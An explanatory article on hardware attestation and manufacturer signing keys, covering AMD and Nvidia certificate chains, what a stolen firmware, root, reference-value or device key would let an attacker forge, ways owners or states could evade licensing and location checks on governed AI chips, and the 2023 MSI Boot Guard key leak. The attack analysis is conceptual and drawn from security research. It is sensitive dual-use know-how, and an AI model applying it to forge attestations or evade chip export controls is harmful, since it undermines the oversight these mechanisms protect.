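# Leaked, stolen or compelled chipmaker signing keys in hardware attestation

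## How does a manufacturer's signature vouch for a chip?

Hardware attestation lets a computer chip give a distant party evidence of what it is and what firmware it has loaded. Firmware is the low-level code that runs before and beneath the operating system. The evidence is a signed statement called an attestation, and the party that receives it and decides whether to accept it is the verifier. Cloud customers are the main users today. A hospital that rents a server in someone else's data centre can demand an attestation before it sends any patient records, and withhold them if the attestation isn't what it expects. Governments are interested in the same kind of evidence because it might show whether the buyer of an exported AI chip is keeping to the terms of the sale.

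All of this depends on a few secret keys that the chip's manufacturer holds. Anyone who gains use of one through a leak, a theft or a government order may be able to make a false statement pass the same checks as a true one. The damage depends on which key it is, because each has a different job.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, the hash function most relevant here, always outputs 384 bits. Changing a single byte of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same SHA-384 hash, so the hash can serve as the file's fingerprint.

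A signature scheme uses a private key and a matching public key. The holder of the private key uses it to sign the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file but cannot make a new one. A certificate is a signed statement about someone else's public key, for instance that it belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. Certificates form a chain in which each key certifies the one below it. The root key at the top certifies itself, so the verifier has to accept it on other grounds. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not who used it or whether they did so willingly.

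### One chip, from power-on

When a chip powers on, its first processor runs boot code from read-only memory. The factory fixes that code in the silicon, and nothing checks it. The code and some values stored in fuses (one-time-programmable bits) form the root of trust, the part of the chip that everything else relies on without verifying it. One of the fused values is typically a hash of the manufacturer's public key, which is much smaller than the key itself.

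The boot code then loads the first piece of firmware from ordinary storage, along with a public key and a signature. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash stored in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. This process, called secure boot, stops if any check fails. The hash in the fuses doesn't have to be the chipmaker's. Under Intel's Boot Guard, it comes from the OEM, the maker of the computer or motherboard.

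Secure boot keeps unsigned firmware off the chip, but it tells nobody outside that it has done so. For that the chip also hashes what it loads and keeps the hash where later code cannot overwrite it. The hash is a measurement. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's server processors build one up for a confidential virtual machine, meaning a customer's virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts against the cloud operator. A small security processor on the same die takes the machine's starting contents page by page and computes

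$D_i = H(D_{i-1}, H(p_i), a_i, t_i, v_i)$

where $H$ is SHA-384, $p_i$ is the page, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ its access permissions. Each value of $D$ feeds into the next. Loading the same pages in another order, or at other addresses, therefore gives a different final number.

The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs the report with its device key, a secret key unique to that chip. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The verifier then follows the certificates from the device key up to the manufacturer's root, checks the signature on the report, and compares the measurements with reference values, the published measurements of genuine firmware.

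As Asad and colleagues point out, a measurement identifies code but does not show whether it is safe, so a backdoored image still gets an accurate measurement. Someone has to decide beforehand which measurements to trust.

### Four keys

Discussions of leaks tend to run together four private keys under the name "the signing key".

| Key | What it signs | Who holds it | What checks the signature |
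|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Each firmware release | The manufacturer, or an OEM for its own firmware | The chip, at boot |
| Attestation root | Certificates for the keys that certify device keys | The manufacturer | The verifier |
| Reference-value key | The list of expected measurements | Usually the manufacturer | The verifier |
| Device key | Attestation reports | One chip, in or derived from its fuses | The verifier |

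Manufacturers usually keep the first three in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that compute signatures internally and do not release the key. This makes a key hard to copy, but does less to stop an insider with access to the machine from using it to produce a signature. A company needs its firmware-signing key for every release, while the attestation root can go unused for years once it has certified the keys beneath it.

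The keys beneath the root may be widely spread. Nvidia (2026) says that for its network switch trays, a central company service manages the root, headquarters holds an intermediate key, and the manufacturing facilities have their own certifying keys, which sign each device's certificate as the device comes off the line. This account covers switches, but Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, have a "provisioner" certificate in the corresponding place, which suggests a similar division of labour.

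### AMD's chain as a worked example

AMD has published its certificate chain in more detail than most manufacturers. Its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines three levels.

The AMD Root Key (ARK), a 4,096-bit RSA key, is at the top of AMD's key hierarchy. AMD has a separate ARK for each product design, so the server processors codenamed Milan and Genoa have different root keys. It binds the public half of the key to every device. The ARK certifies the AMD SEV Key (ASK), named for Secure Encrypted Virtualization, AMD's memory-encryption technology. The ASK is also product-specific, and it certifies the keys of individual chips. The ARK and ASK certificates are both valid for 25 years. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD keeps the ARK in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign the ASK.

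The third level is the device key, which AMD calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. The chip derives it from the version numbers of the firmware it is running and secrets stored in its fuses, so a firmware update gives the chip a new device key. Because the derivation is one-way, a thief who has the key for an old version cannot work out the key for the next. The design is also meant to keep all software from reading the fused secrets, but in 2026 researchers broke that protection on Milan chips with a software-only attack.

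To check a report, a verifier reads the chip's identifier and firmware versions from it and sends them to AMD's Key Distribution Service, which returns the VCEK certificate for that chip at those versions. The verifier also downloads the ARK and ASK certificates. It should compare the ARK with a copy it already has, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake root and a consistent chain below it. It then confirms that the ARK signed the ASK and the ASK signed the VCEK certificate, checks AMD's list of revoked certificates, and verifies the signature on the report. It evaluates the report's contents, including the measurement, nonce and firmware versions, only after these checks. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to set a minimum firmware version, since old firmware may have known vulnerabilities.

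What an attacker can do with a stolen key depends partly on how the report identifies software. It lists AMD's own firmware by version number and gives a hash of the customer's virtual machine. The customer computes the expected hash, which requires every build of the software to be identical to the byte. The verifier has no hash to compare for AMD's firmware, so it relies on the signature check that the chip made at boot.

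AMD can probably compute a chip's device keys itself. Its service creates each certificate on request, without storing it and without involving the chip. The service also accepts requests for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released, so that customers can fetch certificates ahead of an update. On Milan and Genoa, a request can specify any of 128 values for each of three firmware components and any of 256 for the processor's microcode, or about 537 million combinations per chip. AMD does not state it in the specification, but it is hard to see how the service could work unless AMD keeps each chip's secret, or something derived from it. AMD does maintain the seeds for the loaded key, which it offers in place of the VCEK to cloud providers that do not want reports to identify individual chips.

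### The same pattern in Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia added attestation to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation (the H100) and kept it in Blackwell. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a root of trust on the die, a key fused onto each GPU, and a secure boot that runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. It describes attestation as a further step to confirm that the hardware vendors "did the right thing."

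The white paper gives only that high-level description. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), of IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100 and reading patents and open-source driver code. In their account, the GPU's boot memory checks the firmware of a first security processor, and on boards that have a separate controller chip, that chip checks it too. The first processor then verifies the signature on the code that starts the GPU's control processor, and that code verifies the main control firmware. The overall order and the last hand-off are less certain, because the order comes from an Nvidia engineer's forum post and the hand-off happens inside the GPU, where the researchers could not observe it.

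The H100's extracted certificate chain has five certificates (root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation), while AMD's has three. The factory burns a device identity key into the GPU's fuses. At boot, the GPU combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs a certificate for this second key. As with AMD, the key that signs reports therefore depends on the firmware.

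Nvidia handles reference values differently from AMD. An H100 report has room for 64 measurements. The verifier reads the GPU's driver and VBIOS (the firmware stored on the graphics board) versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed lists of expected hashes for those versions, and compares them with the measurements. The lists have their own certificate chain with its own root, so the key that signs reference values is separate from the one that signs reports and could be compromised separately. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which documents the verification software's results, has separate entries for the certificate chains of the report, the driver's list and the VBIOS list. Other entries record whether the nonce matched and whether secure boot and debugging were on.

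Nvidia's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor, so a verifier of a whole server has to check both the processor and the GPU. On the Blackwell system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), that meant checking one report from an Intel processor and another from the Nvidia GPU. This adds a second manufacturer that the verifier has to trust. Neither manufacturer can check the other's work, since each vouches only for its own chips.

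The pattern is not limited to American firms. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype built at Huawei's Zurich research centre on the company's Ascend 910A AI chip. The design removes the host processor from the trusted parts entirely, but still relies on a hardware root of trust on the chip and firmware signed by the manufacturer.

SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a common message format that a device uses to send certificates and signed measurements and to agree on encryption keys with the other party. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a method for deriving keys from measurements. Each boot stage computes a new secret from the previous secret and the hash of the next piece of firmware, $s_{n+1} = f(s_n, H(\text{firmware}_{n+1}))$, so altered firmware gets a different key. Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust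 that chipmakers can build into their own products, and it allows a second signature from the chip's owner.

### Governed chips

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in functions that enforce or report on rules about its use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Under its proposal, the chip would support checkable claims about, for example, how much computation a training run used. A security module would also stop the chip unless it had current firmware and a valid operating licence, which would need periodic renewal. CNAS found many of the necessary parts in chips already on sale and estimated that leading firms could develop the rest in 18 months to four years. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 such mechanisms by readiness and found that those an international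 treaty would need most are the least mature.

Cloud customers use attestation to guard against a dishonest chip operator. When attestation is used for chip governance, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who has physical possession of the hardware, years to work on it and possibly a state's backing. CNAS itself warned that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

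Every check depends on one company's keys mostly for practical reasons. The manufacturer controls the production line when the fuses are still blank, so it alone can say which secret went into which chip. It also writes the firmware, so it is the natural party to sign it and publish the correct hashes. Others can add to this only in limited ways. For example, Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network cards accept certificate chains from customers alongside Nvidia's own, but the separate root-of-trust controllers in its networking equipment support only Nvidia's attestation certificates. Independent verifiers also depend on the manufacturer. Intel runs a verification service that can check Nvidia GPUs on a customer's own premises, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia.

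Asad and colleagues describe AMD's processors as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one." That often suits a cloud customer such as a hospital, because the chipmaker has little reason to care about the hospital's records. A governed chip concentrates trust in the same way. CNAS would allow a regulator to issue the operating licences, but the manufacturer signs the firmware that checks them.

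## What could someone do with each of the manufacturer's keys?

Suppose a chipmaker has released version 7 of its firmware and published the file's hash, H, as the reference value. A verifier sends a chip a nonce and expects back a report with the same nonce, version 7 and the hash H, signed by a device key whose certificates lead up to the chipmaker's root. An attacker has written different firmware, with hash H′, and wants the verifier to accept a chip that is running it, or a chip that doesn't exist.

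How far this gets depends on which of the four keys the attacker holds.

| Key in the attacker's hands | What the attacker can make | What the verifier sees | What still catches the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Altered firmware, labelled version 7, that real chips will run | A genuine chip, version 7, hash H′ | Comparing H′ with H, if the attacker's code did not take the measurement |
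| Attestation root | A certificate for a device key of the attacker's own | An apparently genuine chip, version 7, hash H | The manufacturer's record of real device keys |
| Reference-value key | A signed list that gives H′ for version 7 | Honest chips failing the comparison | An earlier copy of the list; secure boot, which refuses the altered firmware |
| Device key | Reports in one chip's name, from any computer | That chip, version 7, hash H | Revoking that chip's certificate, or noticing it in two places at once |

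### Forged chips and false lists

An attacker with the attestation root doesn't need a chip. They generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, sign a certificate that presents it as the device key of a genuine chip, and use it to sign a report with the verifier's nonce, version 7 and H. The report passes every check, including the hash comparison, since H is public and the attacker can copy it. To catch the fraud, the verifier needs information from outside the certificate chain. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) assumes that the manufacturer keeps a record of each device's public key. A verifier with access to that record would not find the attacker's key in it. A list of serial numbers would not be enough, because the attacker can certify a second key under a real chip's number.

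The root key does not let an attacker change what a real chip runs if the manufacturer signs firmware with a different key. However, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found that AMD used one private key to sign both the firmware and the certificate chain for its first-generation EPYC server processors, codenamed Naples. As far as they could tell, AMD used the same key for the whole Naples series. A thief with that key could have invented fake chips and also taken over real ones.

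The reference-value key is of little use by itself. The attacker can sign a list that gives H′ for version 7, but secure boot still blocks the altered firmware, so no chip ever reports H′. The false list does make honest chips fail, because they report H and the verifier's list now gives H′. That may be enough for someone who wants to shut a rival out of a service. The key is more useful combined with another weakness. If the manufacturer has withdrawn the list for an old release with a known hole, the attacker can sign a new one, and any chip that still accepts the old release will pass. An attacker who also has the firmware-signing key can get altered firmware through attestation, because the chip correctly reports H′ and the verifier finds H′ on the list. A verifier that had kept its own copy of the original list would notice the change.

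A stolen device key gives an attacker the same freedom as a stolen attestation root key, but only for impersonating one chip. The manufacturer certified the device key, so its records show nothing wrong.

### When rogue firmware passes the check

The holder of the firmware-signing key can sign the altered file to make rogue firmware, meaning firmware with a valid manufacturer signature that the manufacturer did not freely choose to release. Any real chip of that product line will load it. But the chip also measures what it loads, so the report contains H′, and a verifier expecting H rejects it. A stolen firmware-signing key should therefore not be enough to fool a careful verifier.

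One condition of that protection is that something other than the rogue firmware takes the measurement. If boot code in read-only memory hashes a file before running it, the file cannot interfere. But the boot code usually measures only the first file, and each later stage relies on the one before it. On a chip where the first loaded firmware computes all the measurements, including its own, a rogue version can report H. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare this to a compiler that hides its own backdoor. They propose stripping down sample chips layer by layer and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, or at least the part that holds the earliest boot code. They still expect ordinary attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering.

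The verifier also has to compare hashes, and it is easier to accept any firmware the manufacturer has signed than to keep track of every release. A verifier that accepts any signed firmware will accept H′ as readily as H. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026), which discusses malware in the laser sensors of self-driving vehicles, makes the general point that a valid signature shows that an image is authentic, not that its code is harmless. An attacker inside a firmware supplier who slips in code before the manufacturer signs gets the same result as one who steals the key.

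The remaining condition concerns the device key. AMD's VCEK depends on the firmware's version number, not its hash. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip derives it on Milan, the first generation with this design. The processor starts from a root seed in its fuses, $s_{255}$, and hashes it again and again:

$$s_{v-1} = \mathrm{hash}(s_v)$$

Version numbers run from 0 to 255. Firmware at version 7 gets $s_7$, the result of 248 rounds of hashing, and the boot code erases the values above it. Someone who steals $s_7$ can compute $s_6$ and every lower value, but not $s_8$. AMD allows lower values to be computed so that a machine can attest at an older version than the one installed. The chip repeats the process for each updatable layer, from the bootloader to the processor's microcode.

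The firmware's contents don't affect this. Rogue firmware with a valid AMD signature and the number 7 receives the same $s_7$ as the genuine release, and therefore the same device key. AMD's service will supply a real certificate for that key, and the rogue firmware can use it to sign a report with any contents. Whoever signs the firmware also chooses its number, and firmware numbered 255 would receive the root seed, from which it could derive the chip's key for every version. The verifier has no hash of AMD's firmware that would reveal the substitution. On these processors, then, a thief with the firmware-signing key seems to need no other key.

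The alternative is to include the hash when deriving the key, as DICE does. The manufacturer has never certified the key that rogue version 7 would get, so the certificate check would fail unless the attacker also had the attestation root. Shen and Qin suggest this change for AMD, but note that machines could no longer attest at an older version and AMD could no longer ship several builds under one version number. Verifiers might welcome having only one build per version, since multiple builds make it harder to know what "version 7" refers to, but the manufacturer would have less room to fix a build quietly.

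Nvidia's H100 is closer to the hash-based design, but the GPU uses its permanent identity key to certify the key that signs its reports. Rogue firmware able to use the identity key could certify any signing key, so the benefit depends on how well the chip prevents later firmware from using the identity key.

### One chip or a whole product line

Researchers have twice shown what an attacker can do with the secrets of a single AMD processor.

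In the 2019 study, Buhren and colleagues extracted the device keys of three Naples processors. To prove it, they published a signature over their paper's title that anyone could check against AMD's certificates. On Naples, the device key stayed the same for the life of the chip, whatever firmware it ran. AMD had already fixed the underlying firmware flaws, but the chips still accepted the old, flawed versions. A customer could not tell from the key whether a machine had the fix.

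One key was enough to impersonate any genuine AMD machine. A cloud provider who held it could sell memory encryption as an extra, leave it off and still pass attestation. The provider would have a commercial motive, since encryption stops it from saving memory by merging identical pages that belong to different customers. The key could also expose virtual machines on servers that had no flaw. Cloud providers routinely move running virtual machines between servers, and the sending server checks that the receiving one is genuine. With an extracted key, the attacker's computer could pose as the receiver and decrypt the memory of any virtual machine whose owner permitted such moves.

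AMD introduced the versioned key to close this gap. In 2026 Shen and Qin defeated it on Milan by extracting the root seed using only software and the access a cloud operator has to its own servers. Earlier researchers had extracted the seed by physically disturbing the chip's power supply. With the root seed, an attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version, so a verifier gains nothing by requiring a recent one. This includes firmware that doesn't exist yet, because AMD issues certificates for future versions in advance. The loaded key, AMD's alternative to the versioned key, is no safer because the versioned key protects it on its way to the chip.

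Shen and Qin reported the extraction to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD told them that an internal expert considered no action necessary, because the attack depended on exploiting an earlier vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That does little to help a customer decide whether to believe a report from a Milan server. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan and make no claim about later generations. Milan chips are ordinary server processors, not AI chips, but Nvidia's confidential mode needs such a processor alongside the GPU.

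How useful a single device key is depends on what the verifier wants to know. A cloud customer wants to know that a genuine machine is running the right software, so a key from any genuine chip will satisfy them. A regulator wants to know about particular chips, so if a company has bought 10,000, the regulator expects 10,000 different identities. The company would have to extract a key from every chip it wanted to hide. Petrie makes a similar distinction, arguing that the most worrying attacks are those that someone can apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

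A file signed with a manufacturer's key works on every chip in the product line, and the attacker can send it by email. The chips may be expensive to replace if the manufacturer cannot repair the damage. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and calculate that replacing that many H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion.

### Escaping a licence

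The most direct reason to want a governed chip's keys is to use the chip without permission. Petrie's 2024 design would make this harder through offline licensing, in which the chip works only while it has an unexpired allowance from a regulator, which it checks without an internet connection.

A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, whose main entries are the chip it is for, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which is about eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its own storage. It checks that the licence is for that chip, that the number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, that the allowance is sensible, and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, adds the cycles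 to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip stops until it finds another licence. An owner who loses the regulator's approval can keep using the chip only until the stored licences run out.

Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could build a robust version in about six months and deliver it as a firmware update, possibly to chips already in use. That is faster than designing new hardware, but the whole scheme then depends on the firmware being genuine.

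Most of the attacks Petrie lists involve tampering by the owner, who might reuse a licence, copy one onto other chips, hoard licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them, interfere with the meter, avoid the firmware's checks on it, or disable the halt. Some of these attacks have simple defences. For example, chips could record used licences in spare fuses, but Petrie guesses that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits, so each licence would have to cover a longer period.

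A successful attack on the firmware or keys would carry over to every chip. An owner may not need a stolen key, because firmware from before the licensing scheme has a valid signature and no licence check. The chip must therefore refuse to go back to that firmware. Petrie relies on a version counter in the chip that only goes up, and wants the chip to attest that the counter has gone up.

If the regulator's private key leaks, chip owners can write their own licences. To guard against this, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group. After a leak, the meter would still run and the firmware would still be genuine. If the chip's attestations listed the licences it had used, the regulator might notice some that it never issued. The manufacturer could also ship new firmware with a fresh public key for the regulator, though owners who benefited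 from the leak would have little reason to install it.

Petrie treats the manufacturer's firmware-signing key as a similar risk, since the key could be stolen or an employee could add a backdoor to the firmware or produce a modified version. This risk looks like the more serious of the two. The regulator's public key is stored inside the firmware, and the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. Someone who can sign firmware can therefore replace the regulator's public key with their own or remove the licence check.

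Device keys and the attestation root don't help directly here. An owner who has extracted a device key can forge reports about the chip, but the chip still stops when its allowance runs out. Forged reports would help if the regulator grants licences based on them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes such an arrangement, in which a chip gets new licences only if auditors have seen evidence that its recent use followed the rules. An owner who forged that evidence would receive real licences.

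### Faking a location

Location checks depend on reports much more than on licences. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds has come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. But the timing only limits the distance to whatever holds the device key, which may not be the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key before shipping a chip abroad can leave the key on a computer near the approved data centre, and that computer will keep replying on time.

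In May 2025, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some check of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year after the act becomes law to require that covered chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The department could choose a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism, and one option is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that scheduled inspections give the owner time to move the evidence and that the deadlines are too long.

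How much the keys matter depends on how chips are tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, lists three options: inspections, attestations by companies and location signals from the chip. The attestations here are statements by a company, not signed reports from a chip. Only the location signal would normally need a secret inside the chip.

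The industry has been inconsistent about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

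By early December 2026 the bill was still not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cited a Politico report that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

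On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small fraction of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also said it would continue to check on chips at customers' sites after delivery. If the tool identifies a GPU by a key inside it, it has the weakness described above, and the customer who runs the tool also has physical access to the chip. A site visit avoids this problem if the inspector looks at the hardware and doesn't rely on what it reports.

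### Governments as attackers

People other than companies and smugglers might also want these keys. Petrie and Aarne's report is about flexHEG, a proposal to put a separate, openly designed processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, and would accept changes to those rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approved them. They list theft of the keys that authorise flexHEG devices among the threats, and distinguish attackers by whether they need to stay hidden.

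A company breaking domestic rules has to hide what it is doing. It can involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report it, although the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens. A state secretly breaking a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists. It may also have helped design the hardware, which would give it a chance to plant flaws that are very hard to find. A state openly breaking a treaty could assign thousands of experts and has no reason to hide damage to its chips. Petrie and Aarne argue that the system does not have to be perfect, only secure enough that most actors would lose more by cheating than they would gain.

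A stolen firmware-signing key changes that calculation in both situations. Inspectors look for broken seals and opened cases, and installing signed firmware causes neither. A state that no longer cares about inspectors can use the key to prepare one file and install it on thousands or millions of chips, instead of having to modify them one by one.

The government of the chipmaker's own country may not have to steal a key. If it can get the manufacturer to cooperate, it can have firmware signed that exempts its own data centres and still reports H. It could also have firmware signed that sabotages other countries' chips. Petrie and Aarne consider sabotage triggered by a signal or a timer, and subtler interference that introduces random errors into AI development, much as the Stuxnet worm interfered with Iran's uranium centrifuges. The foreign owner has to install the firmware, so the sabotage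 would have to be part of an update that they want. Where chips need licences, it is simpler to stop issuing the licences.

These risks affect a treaty even if nobody has misused a key. Suppose two rival states agree to limit large training runs, and each lets the other collect reports from its AI chips. If one company makes all the chips, the state that doesn't host it has to consider that any report from the other side might be forged, since a forged report looks just like a real one. A state whose chips report a violation could also claim that someone with a leaked key had framed it.

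Baker and colleagues consider a verifier, either a state or an international body, that does not trust the chip's designer and so cannot accept the designer's word on anything its keys protect. They say that something has to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates, which appears to require revoking its key. They suggest that the chip could then take its approvals from the verifier instead. They propose that both sides work out the reference values together by emulating a compliant start-up on hardware that protects each side's secrets. Checking the hardware itself is harder, because the verifier would have to confirm that the manufactured chip matches the published design and that the design contains no backdoor.

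Giving the verifier the power to approve firmware would shift the risk to the chip's owner, who would have to worry that a rival state could sign firmware for its data centres. Baker and colleagues recognise the danger of any check that can also switch a chip off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve such actions.

They doubt that today's AI chips could be relied on this heavily. They expect on-chip checks to have unfixable design flaws unless governments make a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, though they accept that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough. They therefore propose supplementing the chips' own reports with evidence that doesn't depend on the chipmaker's signature, such as devices that tap the network between chips, power meters, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes.

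## What did the 2023 MSI leak break?

In spring 2023 an extortion group published files it had stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards. The files included private keys that MSI used to sign its computers' firmware. Although the keys belonged to a computer maker and the products were PCs, not AI chips, the case is useful because outsiders could examine the keys, match them to products on sale and argue in public about the damage.

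### How Boot Guard starts a PC

The most serious of the stolen keys were for Boot Guard, Intel's form of secure boot for PCs. Intel has published little about how it works, so much of the public account comes from *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), a reconstruction by the firmware security company Binarly.

At power-on, the processor looks up a table in the flash chip that stores the motherboard's firmware. The table gives the location of a startup module that Intel writes and signs, which it calls an Authenticated Code Module. The processor's microcode checks the signature and loads the module into a protected part of the processor's cache. The module then checks the files that come from the OEM.

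Boot Guard uses fuses to determine which OEM to trust. *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine* (Hasarfaty, 2019) describes two sets of fuses in Intel's chipsets. Intel sets the first before it ships the chipset, and these fuses determine which of Intel's own signing keys the chip accepts. The OEM sets the second before it ships the computer, and these hold a hash of the OEM's public key and the Boot Guard settings it chose.

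| Link | Who is responsible | What it holds | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup module | Intel writes and signs it | The code that makes the remaining checks | The processor's microcode |
| Fused key hash | The OEM sets it in the factory | A hash of the OEM's main public key | Nothing, as it is part of the root of trust |
| Key Manifest | The OEM signs it with its main key | A hash of a second public key, the policy key | The startup module |
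| Boot Policy Manifest | The OEM signs it with the policy key | Boot settings and a hash of the Initial Boot Block | The startup module |
| Initial Boot Block | The OEM writes it | The first motherboard firmware to run | The startup module, by comparing hashes |

The Initial Boot Block is only part of the motherboard's firmware. Checking all the firmware at this stage would take too long, so the OEM's code in the block has to verify the rest.

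The two manifests let an OEM use one main key for a whole product series and a different policy key for each model. If a policy key leaks, the OEM can create another, put its hash in a new Key Manifest and send out both in a firmware update. A main key leak is much worse, because nobody can rewrite the hash in the fuses. Binarly advised treating Boot Guard as switched off on computers whose main key had leaked.

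Someone who has the main key can write a new Initial Boot Block, put its hash in a Boot Policy Manifest, sign that with any policy key, and then use the main key to sign a Key Manifest that names the policy key. The startup module's checks all pass, and it runs the block, as Intel designed it to.

### The break-in

Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023) dates the attack on MSI to March 2023. The group behind it, Money Message, said it had taken 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded \$4 million. The group listed MSI's source code and firmware development tools on its dark-web site and added "also we have private keys," according to Sophos' *Attention gamers! Motherboard maker MSI admits to breach, issues rogue firmware alert*.

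MSI confirmed an attack on 7 April. Its statement, which appears in Guru3D's *MSI cyberattack confirmed* (2023), gave few details and told customers to download firmware only from MSI's website. That was sensible advice if the group had the keys, because customers could no longer rely on a valid signature and would have to rely on the source of the file instead. MSI didn't pay, and by early May the group had begun to publish the data.

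Kaspersky's *MSI leak* criticised MSI for not mentioning the keys in its public statements. It also criticised companies for keeping keys on the same computers as the code that uses them, and said a firm of MSI's size should use hardware security modules, which would have made the keys much harder to steal.

### What the researchers found

*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives Binarly's later count of the keys. Binarly, whose chief executive is Alex Matrosov, began analysing the leaked files within days of their publication.

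| Leaked keys | Number | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| Boot Guard keys | 4 | 116 MSI products |
| Firmware-image signing keys | 27 | 57 MSI products |
| Intel OEM debug key | 1 | 14 devices from several makers |

Binarly has given two different figures for the first row. Its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), published in July, gave 166 products for the Boot Guard keys. Press reports in May, including Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023), had credited Binarly with the figure of 116, so 166 may be a slip.

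The 27 image keys sign the firmware files that MSI distributes. Kaspersky thought MSI could revoke these keys, but that doing so would take months or years. Kaspersky saw no way to revoke the Boot Guard keys.

The debug key's file turned up in source code from both MSI and ASUS, and Binarly found the key in use on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. The key belongs to two of Intel's low-power platforms, which Intel abbreviates as BXT and GLK. On those platforms it signs the Boot Policy Manifest, some firmware for power management and sensors, and "unlock tokens", which open the chip to a debugger.

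Intel's chips have several levels of debug access. Green is the normal, locked state. Orange opens the parts that belong to the OEM, and Red opens everything to Intel's engineers. The leaked key can authorise Orange access, which, according to Binarly, lets someone with a USB connection control what the processor executes. Matrosov and Pagani therefore call the key more powerful than a Boot Guard key.

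A debugger is a problem for attestation even when every measurement is accurate, because it can change what a program does after the chip has hashed it. But Orange-level access is limited. In a white paper on an earlier debugging flaw, Intel explains that each token works on only one chip, and that the hardware hides certain secrets even from authorised engineers. Those secrets include the EPID private key, which the chip can use to prove that it is a genuine Intel part.

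It is unclear how many real computers would accept such a token. Binarly thought the key might be left over from pre-production builds and that production hardware should reject it. But Binarly had been similarly hopeful in 2022 about Boot Guard keys that leaked with Lenovo firmware, and later found those keys on products people had bought.

### Whose keys were they?

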